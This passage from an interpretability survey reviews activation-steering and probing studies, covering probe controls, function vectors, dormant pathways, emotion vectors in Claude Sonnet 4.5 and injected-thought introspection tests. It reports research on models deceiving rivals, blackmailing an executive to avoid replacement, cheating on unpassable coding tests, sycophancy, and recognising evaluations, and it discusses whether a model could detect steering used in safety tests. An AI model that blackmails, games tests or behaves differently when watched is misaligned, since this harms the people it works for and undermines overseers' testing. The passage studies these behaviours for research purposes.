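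Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They removed the capitulation direction instead of adding it, which amounts to projection steering with a target value of zero at every layer. Removal tests whether the model relies on a direction when it shows a behaviour without steering, while injection tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour.

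| Model | Decoding (AUROC) | Correct answers abandoned, before removal | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the probe's direction prevented about a quarter of the reversals in the 7B Qwen model and had no detectable effect in the other two models. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters, but they tested only three models, and the interval for the smaller Qwen model includes an effect as large as the one in the 7B model. The Llama result is a firmer null because its interval excludes a reduction of that size. In the smaller Qwen model, the direction predicted capitulation better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, so a researcher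 who looked only for statistical significance would have reported a positive result even though removing the direction had no detectable effect.

The evidence on truth concerns the label more than the steering. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, models tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A researcher who trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies has a problem, because the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any such probe

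AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive rivals, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth. Injecting the ally-trained direction to make the model honest might instead push it towards whichever answer is prescribed in that situation, including a lie. The study does not show that steering cannot affect truthfulness, because its initial injection sweep, described earlier, used pushes too small to rule out an effect.

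### Input and output features

Sparse autoencoders have a similar split. Each feature uses one set of weights to detect when it is active and another to write its contribution back into the hidden state. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which provides little evidence about the effect of amplifying it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the text it writes. For example, one feature might be active whenever a text mentions a court, yet amplifying it might not make the model write about law. Amplifying another might reliably produce legal language, although the texts that activate it have no obvious theme. Nadaf reports that Arad and colleagues found the two properties rarely occur in the same feature.

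This helps explain why detection and steering produced such different rankings in *AxBench*. Choosing features by how well they detect a concept favours input features, but steering needs output features. The remedy is to amplify each candidate feature on a few prompts and choose by its effect on the output.

### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, a successful injection is one that beats both the unsteered model and a random vector of the same size.

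| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe is accurate on new inputs and a control probe is not | The hidden states contain information about the label | Whether the model uses it |
| The probe and the control are equally accurate | The test is uninformative | Whether the information is there |
| A probe succeeds and the logit lens fails | The information is present in a form that the output layer does not read directly | Whether later layers convert it into output |
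| A probe succeeds and injection fails at one setting | That vector fails at that layer and strength | Whether another setting or direction would work |
| A probe succeeds and injection fails across many settings, while a known vector works in the same code | Simple addition of this direction is a poor way to control the behaviour | Whether the model uses the information in another way |
| Injection succeeds and the decoders fail | The vector can trigger the behaviour from that layer | Whether a better decoder, or a run in which the model succeeds, would reveal the answer |
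| Injection and decoding both succeed | The direction carries information and can also change the output | Whether the model normally produces the behaviour this way |
| Removing a direction weakens the behaviour, and removing random directions does not | The behaviour depends partly on that direction | Whether adding the direction would cause the behaviour |
| Injection and decoding both fail | These methods found nothing at the layers tested | Whether the information is elsewhere or the measurements are too coarse |

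## Control experiments: does steering recreate the model's own computation?

A direction can carry information and change the output when injected even if it plays no part in how the model normally produces the behaviour. A researcher who reports a successful injection might be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the vector changes behaviour, which requires only a comparison with the unsteered model. A stronger claim is that this direction changes behaviour more than other directions do, which requires control vectors. The strongest, which few studies test, is that the model uses the injected value as it would use one it had computed itself.

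### Random vectors, equal lengths and other tasks

To make a random control, an experimenter draws each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the steering vector. A random vector in d dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with any given direction, or 0.016 for hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. The control therefore contains almost none of the steering direction, and its effect shows what adding a vector of that length does by itself. A control of a different length doesn't show this, a weakness already noted in the early-layer test by Turner and colleagues.

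In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) found that a random vector accounts for some of the apparent gain from steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples of math problems in English, followed by a question in another language. For each language, they computed a vector as the average difference between the hidden states for parallel texts in that language and in English. They added this vector to the prompt's hidden states, usually at the English examples, and compared the results with those from other vectors of the same length. The table gives averages over 12 languages.

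| Vector added | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61.01% | – |
| Vector for the question's own language | 65.87% | 4.86 |
| Vector for the nearest other language | 63.59% | 2.58 |
| Random vector, average of three draws | 62.43% | 1.42 |
| Vector for the farthest language | 62.10% | 1.09 |

The language vector raised the score by 4.9 points over the unsteered model, but random vectors also raised it by about 1.5, so only about 3.4 points depend on the language vector's direction. The own-language vector beat the random one in ten languages, tied in Spanish and lost in Japanese. In Japanese, no setting had helped on the validation questions, so the method added no vector. Each language had only 84 test questions, which makes one question worth 1.2 points, so the small gain from random vectors could be noise.

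Adding a random vector can also move the score in a particular direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it would change the relations between characters. The study added the probe's direction to OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct throughout 100 stories as the model wrote them, subtracted it throughout another 100, and had a language model label the events. At a strength of 16, addition raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points and subtraction lowered it by 24.4. At 32, addition raised it by 26.1 points and subtraction lowered it by 32.7.

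A random vector perpendicular to the probe's direction also lowered the share at both strengths. If it lowers the share by r points, the effects relative to the random vector at a strength of 16 are 17.1 + r points for addition and 24.4 − r for subtraction. Comparing with unsteered stories therefore understates the effect of addition and overstates that of subtraction. Broken stories may explain part of this, because a story without any events scores zero. Addition at a strength of 32 produced seven such stories. Steering still had an effect in both directions relative to the random vector, but Jung and colleagues used only one such vector, whose effect might not be typical. In a pilot with Gemma, addition and subtraction both lowered the share at high strengths, and much of the text degenerated, so someone who tested only subtraction could have mistaken the drop for successful steering.

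Random vectors are an easy control to beat. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector lies mostly along directions the model rarely uses. A vector from another task or language is more like the vector being tested and may share side benefits, such as getting the model to answer in the expected form. If it works equally well, the original vector's success is weak evidence that its effect is specific to the task it came from.

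### An edited value that the model computes from

Control vectors can't show what a model does with the injected value. To test that, Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a task in which they knew how the model should use the value (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. A state is a position on a two-by-two grid and a bit, 0 or 1. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, while the bit also depends on their order. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for updating the bit.

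Let s be the current state and s̃ the same state with the bit flipped. At layer 12, on the token that states the current bit, Shih and colleagues changed the hidden state to

h′ = h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s)),

where μ(s) is the average hidden state for s, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace associated with the bit. The written token stayed the same.

Suppose the text gives the bit as 1 and the edit sets its internal value to 0. A model that computes from the edited value will write 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if the move leaves it alone. A vector that only made 0 more likely would push the model toward 0 even when the move flips the bit, so it would fail that case.

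The next bit matched the edited value in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. With edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen subspace, it matched in about 2% of cases. The control rate is far below 50% because the test used only cases where the original and edited values lead to different answers, and the model nearly always continued correctly from the original value.

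Two further controls make it hard to explain this result as a push towards a particular answer. In the first, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's answer matched the move shown more often than it matched the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. In the second, they copied a hidden state from another sequence whose next bit conflicted with the correct answer for the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and the copied sequence in the rest. The same experiments on Mistral-7B gave agreement of 93% and 94%.

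Decodability alone would not have predicted these results. Because the edited token is the bit, a probe could read the bit perfectly from it in the original model, in a model fine-tuned only on final answers, and in the model trained to write every state. But only the model trained to write every state computed from the edited value, while agreement in the other two stayed near chance.

The edit also had lasting effects when the model wrote its own list of states. Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited token, which were 46% of runs in Q8 and 77% in D8. Among these, the next bit followed the edit in 66% of Q8 runs and 90% of D8 runs, and the final answer followed it in 72% and 85%. The 66% figure was below the 70% threshold they had set in advance.

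The edited value is very compact: one of 3,584 dimensions was enough in Q8, and two were enough in D8. The connections through which later layers read it can be more spread out. Cutting one attention connection removed 94% of the effect in Q8, while cutting a set of four removed 69% in D8.

This is strong evidence that an injected value can act as part of a computation. But the models were trained on an artificial task to write down exactly the value being edited, so the result sets a standard for other steering experiments without showing that they meet it.

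### Function vectors compared with the natural hidden state

Shih and colleagues first tried function vectors, built from the outputs of influential attention heads, on the same Q8 task. These produced the intended next bit in 64% of new cases, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But the function-vector change was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.254. Between 5.7% and 13.4% of the function-vector change's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

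They conclude that the function vector does not simply write to the location they had found. The overlap is still far above the 0.4% expected for a random vector. Since 2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56, the function vector's component along the direct edit is roughly half as large as the edit itself. That component might account for much of the effect, and injecting it alone would test this.

The main comparison used ordinary word tasks without a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker claim, that a function vector recreates the hidden state the model reaches when it has inferred the task from the examples. If it does, copying that natural state into the same place should also work, and so should the vector when shortened to the size of the natural change.

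The control experiments used present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 7 and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 8, with 64 new prompts each. As in Todd and colleagues' work, each prompt had an intact version and a version with shuffled answers. All interventions started from the shuffled version. The score was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of an alternative answer.

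The reference intervention replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the intact prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made both models prefer the correct answer on all 64 prompts. Each number in the table is an intervention's average gain divided by the reference gain.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Function vector at its selected strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
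| Natural hidden state from the intact prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, stretched to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector from the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

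The natural state gave less than 2% of the reference gain, and the shortened vectors had almost no effect. The vectors that worked were 77 times the size of the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At these two sites, successful steering does not restore the state the model would have reached by itself.

The result is weaker evidence about where a model stores task information. The reference includes the final layer, where the last token's hidden state determines the next token, so it reproduces the intact prompt's prediction of that token by construction. The reference is useful as a scale for comparison, but it doesn't show that the earlier states mattered.

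The choice of layers also made a match with the natural state unlikely. Both function vectors combine outputs from attention heads at layer 13 or later, but Shih and colleagues injected them at layers 7 and 8, before the model has computed those outputs. Hendel and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy by copying a natural hidden state, but at a layer they had chosen because copying worked well there. Copying could fail at layer 7 and still work at layer 14.

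In the equal-length controls, only the correct function vector helped much in Llama, but in Qwen three other vectors worked at least as well, including the one from the wrong task. A researcher who had compared the correct vector's score in Qwen (0.544) only with the random vector's (0.175) would have concluded that the correct vector was specific to the past tense.

The scoring may be partly responsible. The alternative answer came from the same set of outputs, so in Qwen's task the score compared the past tense of the right verb with that of a different verb. Any vector that made the model rely less on the shuffled examples and more on the word in the question could raise this score without representing the past tense.

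### Subtracting the vector later and swapping the labels

A large steering vector might still trigger the model's own computation if the first few layers after the injection turned it into a task representation that no longer needed the vector. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the subtraction removes the original vector but keeps whatever the intervening layers added in response.

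The test covered 14 effective vectors, seven per model, from four word tasks. Subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect every time. Much of the effect survived only when subtraction was delayed until layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. By those layers, control vectors had also begun to affect the answer even after they were subtracted. The results therefore show no sign that either model quickly converted the vector into a lasting task state.

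However, a model might naturally keep task information in the residual stream until late layers read it, and removing that information early would have the same result. Failing the test is evidence that a vector isn't converted quickly, but the vector could still resemble something the model uses.

Another possibility is that the vector acts as a general signal for the correct answer. Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then reversed the assignment. Let g₀ and g₁ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when the correct label is 0 and when it is 1. They computed

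S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2.

A vector that always favours the correct label by 1 has g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. One that always favours label 0 by 1 has S = 0 and T = 1.

S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so the vectors pushed slightly away from the correct label on average over the two assignments. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama, so most of the effect in Qwen was a preference for one literal label. These results rule out a general "correct answer" signal in these tests. They are only weak evidence about whether the vectors represent the past tense, because a past-tense vector would have no obvious reason to favour either label.

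Shih and colleagues note that the main comparison covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked there, and intervenes only at the last token of the prompt. Task, layer and strength all differ between Qwen and Llama, so the contrast in the table is not evidence of a general difference between the models. The task state could also be at another token, spread over several layers, or built later in the run.

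### Why different vectors can produce the same behaviour

Several vectors gave Qwen nearly the same gain, which raises the question of whether behaviour can ever single out one of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it can't. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately

αJv,

where J is a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the hidden state. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and both vectors produce the same logits. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J.

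In the toy model from the first section, the output layer ignores the third coordinate, so v = (0.5, −1, 0) and (0.5, −1, 7) have identical effects. Raising both logits by the same amount also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so (1.5, 0, 7) would give the same probabilities too.

In a real model, J changes with the prompt, so two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference has no effect on any prompt, which is much harder to achieve. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8 and found no subspace that has no effect on any later component. Exact equivalence may therefore be rare in the residual stream, where most steering is done, but approximate equivalence is still possible.

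Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct support the idea less than they first appear to, because they do not report the lengths of their steering vectors. They added random perpendicular vectors of length one to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2. If the steering vectors were much longer than one, adding the random vectors barely changed them, so similar scores would be expected.

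A separate test added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the steering vector. This changed the logits further, by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this additional change was smaller than the difference between the effects of the steering vector and a random vector, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry alone would produce a ratio below 1, because adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the injected point by L, while switching to a random vector of length L moves it by about √2 L. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is almost exactly the result in Qwen.

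They also compared difference-of-means vectors with the direction along which the hidden states varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Similar scores are informative only if both vectors clearly change the trait, since two vectors with no effect would also score alike. Braun's vectors from different types of prompt are better evidence, because they worked about equally well on average but often failed on different inputs.

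So two vectors can have the same average effect without being equivalent, and a more detailed test may distinguish them. It is still a mistake to call a vector "the honesty direction" just because it makes a model more honest. Venkatesh and Kurapath recommend adding structural assumptions, such as sparsity or independence between concepts. The state-tracking experiment instead tests what the model does next with the injected value.

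### Dormant pathways

Some directions hardly vary in ordinary use but would change the output if somebody pushed along them. Makelov and colleagues call these directions dormant. They showed how an experiment can activate one by accident, using subspace patching, which is projection steering with the target value taken from another run:

h′ = h + (v·h_other − v·h)v,

where v has length one. Unlike ordinary steering, it uses only values that the model has actually produced, which would seem to make it safer.

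Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third passes x to the output.

When x = 1, patching from a run with x = 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), because the first unit differs between the runs. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the patch produces this output by changing the second unit, which never carries the number in an ordinary run, and leaves the third unit unchanged. Direct addition can do this without a disconnected unit, since adding 2 to the second unit gives the same output.

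For a real case, they used GPT-2 Small and unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to the other person, so the right continuation is "Mary". They trained directions to carry information about the order of the names, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for its effect when patched. The scores measure how far patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

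| What the experimenters patched | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that does not affect three attention heads that matter for this task. The residual-stream direction kept its effect without this part, and it resembled the direction those heads respond to. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion. They recommend patching in the residual stream and checking a direction's role with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

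Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label because the third unit of the toy network, which the network does use to compute its output, fails the same test. Part of the unit's direction lies in the null space of the output weights, and removing that part cuts the effect of the patch to 20% of its original size. With the numbers above, the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5. A direction that loses effect in this test is therefore not necessarily spurious.

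Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Another objection is that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. This objection seems right, because such a direction may not work on any other facts.

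The reply weakens the removal test but does not explain why one direction inside the MLP had more effect than the whole MLP. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a general explanation by proving that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output.

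In the copying network, patching all three units from x = 1 to x = 5 raises the output by 4. This total is the sum of 4 from patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, −4 from patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and 4 from patching the third unit. The first contribution can be described as the activation of a dormant pathway or as one of two existing effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions are possible but think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models. They also found directions with strong effects after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that such directions reflect something the model learned.

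Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. Distributed alignment search usually rewards ever larger effects, so it favours parts of the state whose effect the rest would normally cancel. In one small model, a learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Training the direction to match the natural effect removed most of the excess. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of any learned direction.

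That advice is useful for steering vectors too. Researchers don't train a difference of means for its effect, but they usually choose its strength by its effect, and they choose the heads for a function vector by their effect on the answer. In the experiment by Shih and colleagues, reporting only the function vectors' success would have hidden that patching the whole natural state gave almost no gain where the vectors gave 54% and 82% of the reference.

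## Injection experiments on production and frontier models

Developers can inject vectors into their own commercial models, usually to learn about one model rather than to compare steering methods. They might test whether an internal representation of desperation makes the model more likely to cheat. Such experiments can use long, realistic tasks that most of the small models in academic studies can't do. But developers keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests with another layer, strength or control vector.

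### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes writes as though it were frustrated or pleased. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the model's developer, investigated whether the model's internal representations of emotions also affect what it does.

The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour and circumstances. They then ran the stories back through the model, averaged the hidden states for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average over all emotions.

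To filter out patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers recorded hidden states on neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those states, and removed those directions from every vector.

The first injection experiment tested whether emotion vectors change a model's preferences. The model chose between every pair of 64 activities, which ranged from working with people as partners to defrauding the elderly. Sofroniew and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They injected one emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen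 over a previously equal alternative from 50% to 77%.

They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Vectors that were naturally more active on the preferred activities also tended to raise the ratings more when injected, with a correlation of 0.85. This pattern is better evidence than the success of one or two chosen vectors.

However, the steering strength was 0.5, which means the added vector was half as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. When the model was asked to describe defrauding elderly people, steering with the "blissful" vector at strength 0.3 made it call the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote cheerfully about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in ratings may therefore come from the model losing track of what it was choosing.

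The activity of the two vectors tested across layers, "blissful" and "hostile", predicted preferences about equally well throughout the model, but injecting them had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

The experiments on misbehaviour used much smaller steering strengths, of at most 0.1. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 for this, because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail the executive. In another, the model must write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution can fully pass. The model can admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. The table gives results at a strength of 0.05 for one blackmail scenario and one coding task.

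| Behaviour and vector | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blackmail, "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the code, "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the code, "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Over all seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating was about 5% with the "desperate" vector subtracted at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% with it added. For the "calm" vector, the rate was about 65% with it subtracted and about 10% with it added.

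Adding and subtracting a vector had opposite effects, which a general disturbance would not explain. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion is not enough to cause it. Since both of these vectors lowered the blackmail rate, "calm" may have lowered it partly by disrupting the fairly elaborate plan that blackmail requires. Disruption does not explain the rise to 72% as easily.

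A lower blackmail rate did not always mean better behaviour. Adding the "angry" vector raised the rate up to a strength of about 0.025 and then lowered it. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Subtracting the "calm" vector at 0.1 often had the same result.

The model's text also did not reliably show what had changed. Subtracting the "calm" vector in the coding task produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat without any clear sign of emotion in its writing, so a judge looking for desperate language would have missed the cause.

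Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic when users pushed back on its answers, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. When one user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but with "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings a "profound gift".

There is some evidence that the "desperate" vector also affects behavior without injection. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs each, the vector was more active on the versions that led to more blackmail. Six prompts are very few, and a representation of desperation could become more active as the story becomes more desperate without causing the blackmail. Still, this correlation is consistent with the injection results, and few steering studies report both.

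Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour, but they don't claim that it feels anything. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they are not specific to the assistant. An independent project, *Gemotions*, has repeated the procedure with 171,000 stories on Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B, so outsiders can vary the settings themselves.

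### Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

Language models can describe their own thoughts, but they learned from text full of people doing the same, so their descriptions may be invented. Experimenters can check these descriptions by injecting a known concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested nine production Claude models this way. In the prompt, he told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

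The vectors came from 50 randomly selected words. For each, Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. The injection began just before the question about the injected thought and continued throughout the answer.

Lindsey calls a self-report introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state, so a different state would produce a different report.
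- It does not depend on the model reading its own earlier output and drawing conclusions from it.
- It comes from an internal representation of being in that state. A model that says "love" because a vector pushes it towards the word "love" doesn't qualify.

The experiments tested the fourth condition only indirectly, by first asking a yes-or-no question. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept correctly.

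Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best settings, a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2 or 4. Lindsey chose these settings by their success rate, so the 20% is probably slightly inflated. The strengths multiply the concept vector, so they aren't comparable with the 0.05 and 0.1 in the emotion study. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could be as high as 3%.

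Several controls address simpler explanations. A concept vector might just make the model more likely to answer "yes", so Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise. The model might also report detecting a thought because doing so lets it talk about the concept. When a reworded prompt allowed it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

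Random vectors had no effect until their norm matched that of a concept vector at strength 8. Even then, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 worked about as well as adding one. In both cases, the words the model reported noticing, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern, so the model can apparently detect a change without identifying it.

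Detection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers looked like real detections.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector at tokens before the word, Opus 4.1 became more likely to claim it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier hidden states, and altering those states can easily make the answer false. The effect was strongest when the injection was just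 past the model's middle layer. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

### Does the model detect an injection or just something unusual?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the main test with 500 concepts on open models. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives under three of the seven prompts. The ability seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one.

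Detection rates are a poor measure of a model's ability to detect injections, because they also depend on its tendency to report them. At an injection strength of 2, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, the rate rose to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Assistants often learn during training to deny having thoughts, which may have suppressed accurate reports.

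Another experiment tested whether a single direction that favours "yes" could explain detection. Let u be such a direction, and let a and b be the vectors for two concepts. Injecting a − b moves the hidden state along u by u·(a − b), and injecting b − a moves it by the opposite amount. If u alone explained detection, at most one of the two injections should produce a "yes". But for concepts that Gemma usually detected, both injections produced a "yes" in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs. A single direction can't explain this result, though it does explain some of the differences between concepts.

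The main objection, raised by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, is that the injected trials in these tests are also the only unusual ones. A model that says "yes" to anything unusual would get the same score as one that recognises changes to its hidden states. They added a third kind of trial, with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

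The replication could not include Claude, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections. Both models also frequently described manipulated prompts as injections. This alone would be weak evidence that they confuse the two, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But they still failed to tell them apart when they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither. Llama performed near chance and usually chose injection, while Qwen usually chose neither.

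This is a strong objection to the claim that models recognise interventions on their hidden states. It doesn't show that they lack all access to those states, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that it does. A model could correctly identify the content of a thought but not whether it came from the prompt or from an injection, just as people can remember a fact but forget where they heard it.

A model may not need introspection to name the injected concept, since a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. A successful trial could therefore combine two fairly simple processes: the model detects that something is unusual, and ordinary steering produces the concept's name. Macar and colleagues found that detection and identification do rely on largely separate mechanisms, with identification happening in later layers.

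Two newer designs make some of the simple explanations less likely. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept vector at one of ten tokens and asked the model which one. All three models tested beat the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers wrote the concept word at that position instead of injecting its vector, accuracy stayed low, so the models weren't just spotting an out-of-place word. But a general anomaly detector could also explain this result, provided it can tell where the anomaly is.

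*Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect an injection made earlier in the conversation. The steering is off by the time the model writes its answer, so the vector can't directly push the answer towards "yes" or towards the injected concept. Any effect has to pass through the altered hidden states of earlier tokens.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Whether models notice injections also matters for safety testing. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. One remedy is to subtract a vector that represents awareness of being evaluated and rerun the test. Anthropic used this approach when assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong page about *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The commenter worries that a model able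 to detect the subtraction could infer that it is being tested.

The introspection results give this worry some support, because Opus 4.1 detected subtracted concept vectors about as often as added ones. But it rarely detected either when the prompt didn't mention injections. The commenter also thought models were not yet good enough at introspection for this to make much difference. The commenter was judging models from 2025, and developers would need to repeat the detection test on each new model before relying on the method.

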